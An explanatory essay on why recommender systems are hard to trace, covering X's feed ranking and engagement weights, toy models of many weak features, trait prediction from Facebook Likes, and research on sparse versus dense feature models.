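# Why the decisions of black-box recommender systems are hard to trace

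## How a large recommender turns behaviour into a ranked list

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, films or products, for a particular user. Social networks use recommenders to fill the feed, the scrolling list of posts that appears when someone opens the app. Streaming services and online shops use them to choose what goes on the front page. Large systems work mainly from behaviour. They store what each user liked, answered, watched or skipped, and use it to predict what that user will do with items they haven't seen yet. Items with favourable predictions go to the top.

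People often call such a system a black box because outsiders can see its output but cannot follow the reasons for it. The owner may keep those reasons secret, they may be too complex to follow, or both. The "For You" feed of Twitter, which became X in 2023, is a useful case for separating secrecy from complexity, since the company has published code for it several times.

### Gathering candidates

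Twitter described its feed in a March 2023 engineering post. Users were writing roughly 500 million tweets a day, too many to examine closely each time somebody opened the app. The first stage was therefore a search that took little compute and pulled about 1,500 candidates per request from a pool of hundreds of millions.

On average, half of the candidates came from accounts the user followed. A model called Real Graph estimated how likely any two users were to engage with each other, and the higher the estimate for the user and an author, the more of that author's tweets became candidates. A logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability, then put these tweets in a rough order.

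The other half came from accounts the user didn't follow, and Twitter found these tweets in two ways. The first method searched the network of follows and engagements for tweets that people the user follows, or people with similar tastes, had engaged with. It supplied about 15% of the tweets in the feed. The second method supplied more and used embeddings, which are learned lists of numbers that represent users and tweets so that software can measure how similar they are. One set of embeddings, SimClusters, sorted users into 145,000 overlapping communities and represented each tweet by its current popularity in each community. A tweet could therefore reach someone's feed because strangers in the same community had just liked it, even if the viewer had done nothing new.

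Instagram gathers candidates for its Explore page in a similar way. Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023) describes a "two tower" design in which one neural network takes only information about the user, another takes only information about the item, and each outputs an embedding. Training moves the two embeddings closer together when the user is likely to engage with the item. The candidates are the items whose embeddings are nearest to the user's.

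A post that this stage misses never gets a score. Something may therefore be absent from a feed because the search did not find it, and studying the later ranking would not reveal this.

### What the ranking model receives

Twitter's ranking model, a neural network with about 48 million parameters, then scored each candidate for the user. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. An automatic training procedure sets them by comparing the model's predictions with what users did, shifting each parameter a little to reduce the error, and repeating this over a great many examples. Twitter trained the model continuously on new engagements.

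For each tweet, the ranker took in thousands of features, which are the inputs a model receives. In X's code, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026), a feature can describe the post, the person who wrote it or the person viewing it. One example is whether the author is verified. Verification status alone probably does little to predict whether a particular person will like a particular post. A feature that improves a prediction only slightly over chance on its own is called a weak signal.

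For each tweet, the ranker estimated the probability of ten different engagements, such as the viewer liking, retweeting or replying to it. The system combined these probabilities into one score and sorted the tweets by it. Further rules then removed some tweets and balanced the list, and a last step mixed in advertisements and suggestions of accounts to follow. Each run took under 1.5 seconds on average but used 220 seconds of processor time, which was possible only because many machines shared the work. Twitter ran the process about 5 billion times a day.

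### The scoring rule

The step from many probabilities to one score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Each p is the predicted probability that this viewer will take a particular action on this post, and each w is the weight the company gives to that action. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, point out that the probabilities are forecasts, while the weights are the platform's judgment of how much each reaction is worth.

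Accounts of the 2023 weights disagree on the value of a reply. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* reproduces the revised list from Twitter's README, the explanatory file that accompanies the code: 0.5 for a like, 1.0 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. Li and Gao use the same figures. A reply was therefore worth 13.5 retweets or 27 likes, and Bekavac and Mayer also report the 27-like ratio. But NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* puts a reply at 27 retweets. That figure may come from confusing likes with retweets, or from an earlier version of the README, because Twitter revised the list soon after the release.

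Unfavourable reactions carry negative weights. The software vendor PostEverywhere, citing the same README, lists a weight of −74 for negative feedback, such as asking to see less of an author, and −369 for reporting the post.

Suppose two posts are candidates for the top of a feed. Post A is a friend's holiday photograph, and post B is a combative opinion about parking. The probabilities below are invented and cover only four of the actions.

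| Action | Weight (2023) | A: probability | A: contribution | B: probability | B: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Retweet | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.01 | 0.135 | 0.04 | 0.540 |
| Negative feedback | −74 | 0.0005 | −0.037 | 0.003 | −0.222 |
| **Score** | | | **0.218** | | **0.353** |

Post B ranks above post A because its small chance of a reply outweighs everything else, even though the viewer is four times as likely to like A and six times as likely to object to B.

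X has since changed the weights. *X published the real rules of reach* (Foreground Digital, 2026) lists the values from the August 2026 code: a like and a repost (the new name for a retweet) stay at 0.5 and 1.0, a reply drops to 5.0, and a tap on "not interested" counts −43.2. If the negative feedback in the example is such a tap, post A now scores 0.148 and post B 0.105. This reverses their order, although the predictions about the viewer are unchanged.

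Each weight multiplies the predicted chance that this viewer will take a particular action, such as liking or reporting the post. The chance of a report is usually minute, and according to a comment in the code, one purpose of the weights is to make such rare actions large enough to affect the order. After the August release, many people divided the weight of a report, −234, by that of a like, 0.5, and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted walk-through of the August code, explains that the formula contains no count of likes or reports.

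Because the score is a weighted sum, any predicted action can substitute for any other at a fixed rate, which Li and Gao call engagement fungibility. With the 2023 weights, a 1% chance of a reply adds 0.135 to the score, the same as a 27% chance of a like. The total alone does not show which of the two raised a post's score, but the separate terms do, so the weighted sum is the easiest part of the system to explain. It is harder to explain why, in the step before, the model predicted a 4% chance that this person would reply to this post.

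### The feed since 2026

PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported that X published the code of a rebuilt feed on January 20, 2026. The new feed keeps the weighted sum but replaces the model that supplies the probabilities.

X adapted the new ranker from its own language model, Grok. Both are transformers, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. Transformers are good at processing sequences, and the ranker processes a user's sequence of engagements (likes, replies, shares and so on) as a language model processes a sequence of words. In the May 2026 version of its README, X (2026) states that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from the system.

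For each request, the system now fetches the viewer's recent engagements and the list of accounts they follow. It collects recent posts by those accounts from a store called Thunder, and posts by everyone else from Phoenix, a two-tower search like Instagram's. It looks up each candidate's text, media and author. The first filters then remove duplicates, posts that are too old, posts the viewer has already seen, posts from blocked or muted accounts, and posts containing muted words.

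The transformer scores the remaining candidates. The May README lists fifteen predicted actions, including clicking, lingering on a post, and following or blocking the author. The walk-through of the August code puts the number at about sixty. When scoring, the model can compare each candidate with the viewer's history but not with the other candidates, so a post gets the same prediction whatever else is in the batch. This makes a decision easier to trace, because the rest of the batch can be ruled out as a cause of the prediction.

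Scores are easier to trace only up to the weighted sum, because some later adjustments depend on the other posts in the batch. According to the walk-through, a second post by the same author keeps only 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%. Posts from accounts the viewer does not follow keep 75%. A later step spreads out similar posts. In the example above, post A led under the August weights with 0.148. If its author has another, higher-scoring post in the same batch, A falls to 0.093 and post B overtakes it, for a reason unrelated to A's content or the viewer's opinion of it.

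From a few thousand candidates, the system selects 50 posts and shows 35. The other 15 are spares, because a final check may still remove posts that are deleted, violent or otherwise unsuitable. The system inserts advertisements last, and it can move ordinary posts again so that those next to each advertisement are acceptable. Someone who refreshes the feed within three minutes may get posts from the batch that the system has already scored, so predictions are not always made at the moment the user opens the app.

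The settings also keep changing. In the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who reads each release, reports that by December 2026 a like counted for 0.708 and "not interested" for −55.72. An explanation of a post's rank in August may therefore be wrong for the same post and viewer in December.

### Inputs that lost their names

A hand-built feature is a quantity that an engineer chose to compute and name. The Real Graph estimate is one example. A model produced it, so it was not fully transparent, but a person who saw a high value knew it meant roughly that the two users tended to engage with each other.

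The transformer receives no such summary. If the closeness of two users matters for a prediction, the network has to derive it from the sequence of past engagements, and the result exists only as unlabelled numbers inside the network. The raw entries still have plain descriptions ("liked this post", "replied to that one"), so an engineer can list the inputs. But there are no longer named quantities between the raw record and the prediction, where the engineer would probably have looked first.

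X's reason for the change is sensible, since it makes the systems that prepare and deliver the data much simpler. That made the recommender easier to run, though harder to interpret in this one respect. X's claim about eliminating features seems to concern how the system judges relevance, and many of the parts around that judgment can still be identified by name. The same README mentions components that look up engagement counts and the overlap between two users' follows, and the discount for strangers' posts is clearly a hand-written rule.

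### Secrecy and complexity

Bekavac and Mayer trace the opacity of recommender systems to "technical complexity and deliberate corporate secrecy". A practical way to tell the two apart is to ask whether publishing the system's details would remove the opacity.

Some parts of a recommender are hard to trace only because the company keeps them secret, and publishing them solves that problem. Until August 2026, for example, outsiders could not know how heavily X's rebuilt feed penalised posts it predicted a user would report. X then released the number, as TechCrunch reported in a story excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The releases still leave out a good deal, some of it for defensible reasons. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell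 us?* that Twitter could not release its trained models or the data behind them without violating users' privacy.

Even if X published everything, its recommender would still be hard to trace because it is so complex. Part of the difficulty is the amount of software. The repository that Bekavac and Mayer audited, from X's 2025 release, runs to roughly 615,000 lines across dozens of services, and they judged that reading it from the bottom up was not realistic. Enough people with enough time could still map a program that size, but the learned parameters are harder to understand. Narayanan stresses that models learn how to rank tweets from users' past engagement, rather than following a ranking specified in the code. If the system behaves as though people who argue about parking should see more arguments about parking, that rule is spread across the parameters, and even X's own engineers,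 who have full access, have to search for it.

An explanation of a recommendation identifies which inputs or settings mattered and how the result would have differed without them. This is different from a complete record of the computation, which a company with full access could produce without much difficulty. If each of the 48 million parameters in the 2023 ranker took part in one multiplication per candidate, then scoring 1,500 candidates took about 72 billion multiplications. A computer could record every one of them exactly, but a person reading one multiplication per second would need more than two thousand years to read the record for a single feed.

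## How thousands of weak signals add up to an accurate prediction

A ranking model such as Twitter's uses thousands of inputs, many of them weak signals, to predict what one person will do with one post. This can work because, when the model adds the inputs up, their errors tend to cancel while the small amount of information in each accumulates. A toy model shows how accurate the prediction can become and what can keep it from improving.

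### Adding up two thousand weak features

The model comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, who used it to study how small changes to many inputs can fool a classifier. The thing to predict is a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Let +1 mean that a viewer will reply to a post and −1 that the viewer won't. Each of d features equals the label times a small number η (eta), plus random noise:

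xᵢ = ηy + noiseᵢ

The noise follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and it is independent across features. If η is 0.05, a feature averages 0.05 for people who will reply and −0.05 for people who won't, and the typical noise is twenty times as large as either average. Guessing the label from the sign of a single feature is right 52% of the time.

Now add the features together, and suppose that y is +1. The signals all point the same way, so they sum to dη. The noise partly cancels. Variances of independent quantities add, so the total noise has variance d and standard deviation √d. The sum has the correct sign unless the noise outweighs the signal, which gives

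accuracy = Φ(dη / √d) = Φ(η√d)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below z. The case y = −1 is the mirror image.

With 2,000 features, the signal is 100 and the typical noise is about 45, so the sum is right 98.7% of the time. The original model also contains one strong feature, which is right 95% of the time in the paper's example. The weak features combined are more accurate than it is, so a model trained purely for accuracy will rely heavily on them.

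Deleting any hundred of the 2,000 features leaves the accuracy at 98.5%, and deleting half of them leaves it at 94.3%. The accuracy comes entirely from these features, but no single one is necessary, so it is hard to say which ones are responsible for a prediction.

### When the errors agree

All of this depends on the noise being independent. Suppose instead that the noise in every pair of features has a small correlation ρ (rho) because part of it has a common source. For example, if someone lends a friend their phone for an evening, dozens of likes may mislead the recommender in the same direction, and adding them up will not cancel the error.

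The variance of the total noise then gains a term for every pair of features and becomes d + d(d − 1)ρ. The formula changes to

accuracy = Φ(η √(d / (1 + (d − 1)ρ)))

With 2,000 features and a correlation of 0.01, the signal is still 100 but the typical noise rises to about 205, so accuracy falls from 98.7% to about 69%. An analyst would need records of nearly 40,000 people to distinguish such a small correlation between two features from zero by the usual statistical standard.

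More features hardly help, as these values show:

| Number of features | Accuracy, independent noise | Accuracy, correlation 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| 100 | 69.1% | 63.8% |
| 500 | 86.8% | 67.6% |
| 2,000 | 98.7% | 68.7% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 69.1% |

Any number of these features can predict no better than 1/ρ independent ones, which is 100 here. Accuracy therefore cannot exceed Φ(η/√ρ), or 69.1%.

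The toy features are all alike, so no other weights would do better. Real features differ, and a trained model can sometimes correct for part of the error they share. If one feature mostly reflects that error (an unusual burst of activity, for example), the model can give it a negative weight and so subtract the error from the rest. The 69% is therefore not an estimate for any real recommender, but the example does show that having many features doesn't guarantee accuracy.

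Deliberate interference is an extreme case of shared error. Tsipras and colleagues consider an adversary who shifts every weak feature by 2η against the true label. In the example with independent noise, this is 0.1, a tenth of the typical noise in one feature. The shift cuts accuracy from 98.7% to 1.3%, even though losing a hundred features barely changes the sum.

Signals from real behaviour are rarely independent. If they were, then among people who will respond to a post in the same way, knowing one of their past actions wouldn't help you predict the others. But among people who reply to posts about parking, those who like a football club's page are presumably more likely to like its striker's page too, so the second like adds little information.

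*Enhancing Transparency and Control when Drawing Data-Driven Inferences about Individuals* (Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues, 2016) compared two methods of making predictions from Facebook Likes. Logistic regression sets all its weights jointly, so it can divide the credit among overlapping Likes. Naive Bayes treats each Like as separate evidence. It tended to count overlapping Likes twice, and its predictions were slightly less accurate.

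### Predicting traits from Facebook Likes

*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) is the best-known demonstration that trivial actions add up. The researchers recruited 58,466 volunteers in the United States through a Facebook application called myPersonality. The volunteers shared their profiles and Likes, and many also took personality and intelligence tests or answered surveys. Likes at the time covered pages about things such as products, musicians and books, as well as slogans and jokes. The volunteers had an average of 170 Likes each, though half had 68 or fewer.

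The researchers built a table with a row for each user and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, entering a 1 where the user had that Like and a 0 elsewhere. They compressed the columns into 100 components (30 for traits with less data), each a weighted combination of Likes that tend to occur together. They then used regression to predict each trait from the components. They fitted each model on nine tenths of the users and tested it on the remaining tenth, rotating until every user had been in a test group.

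For traits with two values, accuracy here means the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model correctly ranks two random people, one from each group. Guessing would score 50%.

| Groups to tell apart | AUC |
|---|---|
| African American and Caucasian American | 95% |
| Men and women | 93% |
| Gay and heterosexual men | 88% |
| Democrats and Republicans | 85% |
| Christians and Muslims | 82% |
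| Lesbian and heterosexual women | 75% |
| Parents separated before the user was 21, or stayed together | 60% |

These figures are AUCs, which are easily mistaken for the share of people the model classifies correctly. Only 4.3% of the men in the sample counted as gay, so a rule that called every man heterosexual would classify 95.7% of them correctly but have an AUC of 50%.

For traits on a scale, the study reports correlations between predicted and actual values of 0.75 for age, 0.43 for openness to experience, 0.39 for intelligence and 0.17 for satisfaction with life. The figure for openness is close to the correlation of 0.50 between people's scores when they took the same openness test twice.

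Kosinski and colleagues labelled users gay if their profiles said they were interested only in people of the same sex. Fewer than 5% of these users had liked an explicitly gay page such as "Being Gay". (*The Impact of Cloaking Digital Footprints on User Privacy and Personalization* (Goethals, Matz and colleagues, 2023) describes the 5% as a share of users whom the model *predicted* to be gay, which is a different group.) The model therefore had to rely on popular Likes that were only moderately indicative, such as Britney Spears and "Desperate Housewives". Some useful Likes had no apparent connection with the trait they predicted. For example, "Curly Fries" was among the best predictors of high intelligence.

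The researchers also varied the number of Likes, using 500 users who had at least 300 each. Predictions from a single random Like were better than guessing, and further Likes raised the accuracy by less and less. Accuracy in the toy model also flattens, even when the noise is independent, so this pattern alone does not show that the Likes carry overlapping information.

Later work supports the main result but shows its limits. Goethals and colleagues used a larger extract of the myPersonality data and got an AUC of 95.2% for predicting gender and 89.4% for identifying gay men. Because the data come from the same project, this checks the method more than it tests the result on other people. For personality, *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis of digital traces in general, which found correlations from 0.29 for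 agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. A correlation of 0.40 accounts for 16% of the variation between people, so a prediction that combines many weak signals can still be rather weak.

In the toy model every person has a value for all 2,000 features, whereas users in the larger extract had typically liked only about a hundred of 115,326 pages. The model draws on a very long list, but the evidence for one person comes mainly from the few pages they liked. Other Likes can replace that evidence. When Goethals and colleagues hid the Likes that had led a model to target people as Republicans, the Likes these people added later made more than 80% of them targets again.

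### Whether more features keep helping

If a few features held most of the information, adding the rest would soon stop improving the predictions. De Cnudde, Martens and colleagues (2020) tested this in *A Benchmarking Study of Classification Techniques for Behavioral Data*, using data such as the films people had rated, the places they had visited and the things they had bought. They ranked the features by how informative each was alone, gave the models the best ones first, and measured the AUC as they added more.

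The result depended on how finely the data recorded behaviour. In the largest data sets, with more than a million features, the accuracy curve was still getting steeper when the last features were added (such curves usually count features on a logarithmic scale). In many smaller data sets it flattened, and in some the least informative features made the predictions worse. So an engineer who keeps only the most informative features is likely to lose accuracy when the records of behaviour are very detailed.

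The study also compared dense models, with a little weight on each of many features, and sparse models, with nearly all the weight on a few. The difference comes from how training penalizes large weights. An L1 penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, while an L2 penalty shrinks them all but leaves most in use. Across 41 data sets that recorded only whether each action had occurred, dense logistic regression had the best average rank of the eleven methods. Its lead over the sparse version was not statistically significant, partly because many of the data sets were variants of one another and only 15 were used in the test.

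De Cnudde and colleagues suspect that practitioners often choose sparse models because they confuse sparse data with a need for a sparse model. Behavioural data are sparse because each person takes only a tiny fraction of the possible actions, but that doesn't mean the model should ignore most of those actions. When many actions each make a small but real contribution to the prediction, a model with few weights is easy to read but may be less accurate.

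### Evidence from working recommenders

The length of the user history is a natural way to measure how many weak signals a working recommender has. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LLaTTE*, varied this length for a model that ranks advertisements at Meta. They measured error as normalized entropy, which compares a model's probability forecasts with those of a rule that predicts the average rate for everyone. The error fell each time they doubled the history, from 200 past events to 1,600. For the same amount of extra computation, longer histories improved the predictions more than a larger network did.

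Even the small changes found in such studies matter at this scale. Meta's deployed version reduced the error by about 0.25%, and conversions (actions, such as purchases, that follow an advertisement) rose by 4.3% on Facebook's Feed and Reels.

Xiong and colleagues also varied the mix of events in a history of 1,000 events. A conversion is a strong signal and an ad view is a weak one, but a history of 500 conversions and 500 views gave better predictions than one of 1,000 conversions. Conversions are rare, so a history made up only of conversions had to include older ones that might no longer reflect what the person wanted, while the views were recent.

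Each additional event still contributes less than the one before. *PRISM* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gave another Meta recommender a richer embedding for each past event, representing how the item related to that user at the time. The error fell by 0.06% with 26 such events, 0.10% with 76, 0.13% with 135 and 0.17% with 240. Doubling the number of events multiplied the reduction by about 1.38.

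In the toy model, independent and equally informative features would reduce this kind of error almost in proportion to their number, as long as the total gain is this small. Going from 26 events to 240 would then have multiplied the gain by about nine, but the gain less than tripled. The events may overlap in the information they carry, or the older ones may be less informative, and these measurements can't separate the two explanations. Overlap is plausible, since *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2024) describes user behaviour as repetitive over time, and its training method uses this repetition to drop part of the longest histories with negligible loss of quality.

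A larger model does not always make up for missing or exhausted information. *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders* (2026) fitted curves of performance against model size for three types of recommendation task, and on one the best result was already close to the curve's estimated ceiling. *MTGR* (2025), on a recommender at the Chinese delivery company Meituan, reports that predictions became much worse without features that combine the user with the candidate item (for example, how often this person has ordered from this restaurant), and that no increase in scale compensated. This suggests that leaving the network to work out such relationships, as X's rebuilt feed does, can reduce accuracy, at least in some systems.

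Pinterest has tested the opposite change by removing features from a model already in use. In *FORTE*, Arun, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied a model that uses 111 features to score how well an image matches a search. They looked for features whose values they could scramble or blank out with little effect on the predictions, and grouped them into sets of 32, 48 and 59 features, each including the previous set. They then retrained the model once without each set and tested the retrained models on live traffic.

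Pinterest removed the set of 48, or 43% of the model's features, without harming the measures it was tracking. This resembles the toy model, except that the engineers had picked out the weakest features and could not have removed just any 48. Removing 59 worsened one of the secondary measures, and Pinterest rejected that version. The extra eleven features had looked as dispensable as the others. Tests on stored data had found no meaningful difference between the three retrained models, and the problem appeared only when people used the search.

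## Why the responsible features often cannot be singled out

Pinterest's tests on stored data did not show which of its weakest features were safe to remove. Even when a model predicts well, often nobody, including its builders, can say which features are responsible. There can be too few examples to distinguish a useful feature from one that only looks useful by chance. The features can also overlap so much that many different sets of them would predict equally well, in which case more examples may not help.

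### Useful features hidden among useless ones

In the toy model of two thousand weak features, every feature was slightly useful. In *Feature Selection by Higher Criticism Thresholding*, Donoho and Jin (2008) studied a harder case, in which most features are useless and nobody knows which. They call this the rare/weak model because the useful features are few and each has little effect. They had in mind fields such as genetics, where a study may measure thousands of genes in a few dozen patients.

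The model has p features and n training examples, each labelled +1 or −1. A useful feature has the same form as in the toy model, and a useless one is pure noise. A fraction p^(−β) of the features are useful, so a larger β makes useful features rarer.

A second parameter, r, sets how clearly the useful features stand out in the training examples. To test a feature, you multiply its value in each example by that example's label, add up the results and divide by √n. This gives the feature's z-score. The z-scores of useless features scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Those of useful features scatter just as widely around

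τ = √(2r log p)

where log is the natural logarithm. The luckiest of p useless features reaches a z-score of about √(2 log p). If r is below 1, a typical useful feature therefore scores lower than the luckiest useless ones.

The classifier keeps each feature whose z-score is beyond some threshold, in either direction. For a new example it adds up the values of these features, reversing the sign of those with negative z-scores. Donoho and Jin worked out when this succeeds with the best possible threshold, as the number of features grows and the number of examples stays far smaller. The strength r has to exceed a boundary, ρ*(β):

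- ρ*(β) = 0 for β up to 1/2
- ρ*(β) = β − 1/2 for β between 1/2 and 3/4
- ρ*(β) = (1 − √(1 − β))² for β between 3/4 and 1

Above the boundary, accuracy tends to 100%. Below it, accuracy tends to 50%, which is guessing. But success doesn't mean that the classifier has found the useful features, as the results for β = 0.6 show:

| Strength r | Classification | Useless share of the selected features, in the limit |
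|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Fails | |
| 0.1 to 0.2 (Region I) | Succeeds | 100% |
| 0.2 to 0.6 (Region II) | Succeeds | Falls from 100% to 0% (50% at r = 0.3) |
| 0.6 to 1 (Region III) | Succeeds | 0% |

A problem with β = 0.6 and r = 0.15 is in Region I, so classification succeeds although nearly all the selected features are useless. With a million features, about 251 are useful, and their typical z-score is 2.04. About 42,000 useless features score at least that far from zero by chance. Under Donoho and Jin's formulas, the most accurate classifier uses a threshold of about 3.35, which keeps about 24 useful features and 808 useless ones. A stricter threshold does not isolate the useful features. At 5, for example, on average less than one feature of each kind remains.

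The classifier still works because, as in the toy model, the noise partly cancels while the 24 useful features reinforce one another. With ten training examples, it would be right about 70% of the time, whereas someone who knew the 251 useful features could be right almost every time. Accuracy also approaches the predicted 100% very slowly. At this point in the diagram, the signal-to-noise ratio grows roughly as p^0.05, ignoring logarithmic factors, so doubling it takes about a million times as many features.

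In a later review, *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, Donoho and Jin (2015) describe such evidence as substantial in total but spread out, with each piece very weak. They recall that many geneticists once hoped to find one gene clearly responsible for each common disease. Much research now starts from the assumption that many genes each have a small effect.

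*Multiclass Classification with Rare Useful Features* (Moryoussef and Kipnis, 2026) extends the theory to more than two classes. The boundary stays the same if the number of classes is fixed, but if that number grows in proportion to log p, the useful features have to be stronger. Below the boundary, no classifier beats guessing in the limit, so the failure isn't a weakness of the thresholding method.

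### When many features share a cause

In the rare/weak model, a correct list of useful features exists even if nobody can find it, but there may be no short list when features overlap.

Suppose a person's interest in football is a hidden quantity with variance 1, and a recommender records 100 actions, each equal to the interest plus independent noise of the same variance. This is a latent-factor model, in which many inputs reflect a few hidden causes. The best linear estimate of the interest gives every action the same weight, 1/101, and captures 99% of the variation in the interest. An estimate from any ten of the actions captures 91%, and there are about 17 trillion ways to choose the ten. An engineer who found one set of ten that predicts well would therefore be wrong to conclude that its actions matter more than the others.

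Liao, Ma and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Benign Overfitting in Economic Forecasting via Noise Regularization* (2023). As more inputs reflect the hidden causes, the sum of the squared weights shrinks towards zero, while the forecast becomes as accurate as one made from the hidden causes themselves. The theorem concerns the weights that unlimited data would give, so collecting more examples does not concentrate them on a few features. The result requires that the inputs predict the outcome only through the hidden causes. An input with its own direct link to the outcome can carry most of the weight, as may happen when someone always answers one particular friend.

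Liao and colleagues also found that removing useless features can make forecasts worse when a regression has no penalty on large weights and the number of remaining features is close to the number of examples. Adding columns of random numbers helped, because they limit how closely the model fits chance patterns in the real features. In forecasts of countries' economic growth, adding these columns reduced the error from 20.24 with the original 60 predictors to about 1.0. A feature can therefore improve a model's predictions without containing information about the outcome.

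Bratsberg, Thoresen and Goeman (2025), in *Bad estimation, good prediction*, simulated data in which three hidden causes generated up to 10,000 features. They fitted the lasso, a sparse linear regression with an L1 penalty, to 100 training examples. As they added features, the predictions improved because the features together contained more information about the hidden causes, but the estimated weights moved further from the true ones. With 100 examples the lasso can keep at most 100 features, and the true weights were spread over thousands.

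They then deleted every feature the lasso had selected and refitted it on the rest, so the second set shared no features with the first. In the simulation, the error above that of the best possible linear prediction rose by only about 9%. By the fifth set it had risen by 84%, so the sets were not quite interchangeable.

The same procedure gave a less clear result on real data. Bratsberg and colleagues used the activity of 4,948 genes in 289 breast tumours to predict whether the cancer would spread within five years. The table gives the AUC for the lasso and for the elastic net, which combines the L1 and L2 penalties and keeps many more genes.

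| Set of genes | AUC, lasso | AUC, elastic net |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.654 | 0.693 |
| Second | 0.675 | 0.678 |
| Third | 0.593 | 0.666 |
| Fourth | 0.521 | 0.661 |
| Fifth | 0.516 | 0.649 |

The lasso's first two gene sets predict about equally well, and its last two predict little better than chance. The informative genes are unlikely to have run out by then, because the elastic net's first set alone contained 859 genes on average, against 26 for the lasso, and the genes left after four rounds of removing such sets still gave an AUC of 0.649. The remaining information was probably spread too thinly across genes for the lasso to detect in 289 samples.

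The same problem had already arisen in breast cancer research. In 2002, a team built a prognostic test from the 70 genes that correlated most strongly with the outcome in 78 patients. *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer* (Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues, 2005) showed that the same data contain several different sets of 70 genes that predict survival about equally well. Gene lists from separate studies also differed. One published list had 456 genes and another had 231, with 17 in common.

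Some of this disagreement comes from small samples. Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, pooled eight data sets and derived gene lists from samples of different sizes. The lists overlapped more as the samples grew, but even with 600 tumours the average overlap was only 16.6%. The predictions converged much sooner, with those from different lists matching on up to 94.6% of the outcomes at 300 tumours.

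The hidden causes may be easier to identify than the features. *Pathway analysis reveals functional convergence of gene expression profiles in breast cancer* compared two gene signatures that had only two genes in common and found both rich in the same 142 groups of related genes. By analogy, it may be safer to say that someone saw a post because of an interest in football than because of one particular Like.

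### The dispute over sparse and dense data

Researchers disagree about how often real data are dense in this way, and economists have debated it most directly. In *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021) tested six well-known data sets. They used Bayesian statistics, which starts with an assumption about which weights are plausible, called a prior, and updates it using the data. In their prior, each weight is zero with probability 1 − q and otherwise comes from a bell curve centred on zero. They estimated both q and the width of the curve. A q near 0 indicates a sparse model, and a q near 1 a dense one.

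| Outcome | Possible predictors | Observations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US industrial production | 130 | 659 | q around 0.23, unclear which predictors |
| Economic growth of countries | 60 | 90 | Dense |
| US stock market premium | 16 | 68 | Too little information |
| Returns of individual US stocks | 144 | 1.4 million | Intermediate, unclear which predictors |
| Murder rates in US states | 284 | 576 | Sparse |
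| Court rulings on property seizures | 138 | 312 | Dense |

Only the murder data had a clear sparse pattern. The analysis of that data included the square of income 65% of the time and nearly all the other predictors rarely. For industrial production, the best models used about 30 of the 130 predictors, but no particular 30 stood out. Averaging over many models generally gave better forecasts than choosing one small model.

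Fava and Lopes (2020), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, responded to an earlier version of the paper by arguing that the prior favours dense results. A bell curve concentrated near zero makes a tiny weight almost indistinguishable from no weight, so the analysis may include many irrelevant predictors. To check, they added two columns of random numbers to each of five data sets. The analysis included these columns 71% and 48% of the time in the stock market data, about 55% in the growth data, and less than 4% in the murder data. They drew only one pair of columns per data set, so the exact percentages may partly reflect chance.

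Fava and Lopes then replaced the bell curve with a distribution that allows more large weights. For industrial production, only 7 of the 130 predictors now appeared more than half the time. For the court rulings, the number fell from 106 to 30. This is a serious objection to reading q as a count of the features that matter. It is a weaker objection to the other finding, that researchers often cannot identify the right predictors from the data, and Fava and Lopes agree that nobody should assume sparsity without evidence. *Economic Predictions with Big Data* concedes that its method may do badly if the bell curve describes the true weights poorly.

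*The Fragility of Sparsity* (Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard, 2023) tested for sparsity without a prior. It compared sparse estimates with those from ordinary regression, which should nearly agree if the truth is sparse. The tests tended to reject sparsity in all three applications, including a version of the crime data, the one case that Giannone and colleagues had found clearly sparse.

One difficulty is that sparsity depends on how the features are encoded. Suppose a person's reply depends only on how many football pages they have liked. A model that receives this total needs one weight, while a model that receives a separate feature for each page needs hundreds to make the same predictions. Replacing hand-built summaries with raw histories, as X did, can therefore turn a sparse description into a dense one. Kolesár and colleagues found that even trivial choices that don't affect ordinary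 regression, such as which category of a variable serves as the baseline, moved the sparse estimates, sometimes by two standard errors or more.

Recent work in finance is still divided over whether sparse models, which use few features, perform better than dense ones, which use many. *The Co-Pricing Factor Zoo* (2026) found strong support for a dense model of asset prices, and forcing the model to be sparse worsened its performance. In *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026), the sparse model did better as the number of candidate features grew. With the largest set, its monthly returns were higher than the dense model's at the 25th, 75th and 90th percentiles and slightly lower at the 10th.

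### What billions of examples change

These results come mostly from genetics and economics, where examples are scarce. The rare/weak theory assumes that the number of examples grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of features, so there are far fewer examples than features. A platform that fills billions of feeds a day has far more examples than features.

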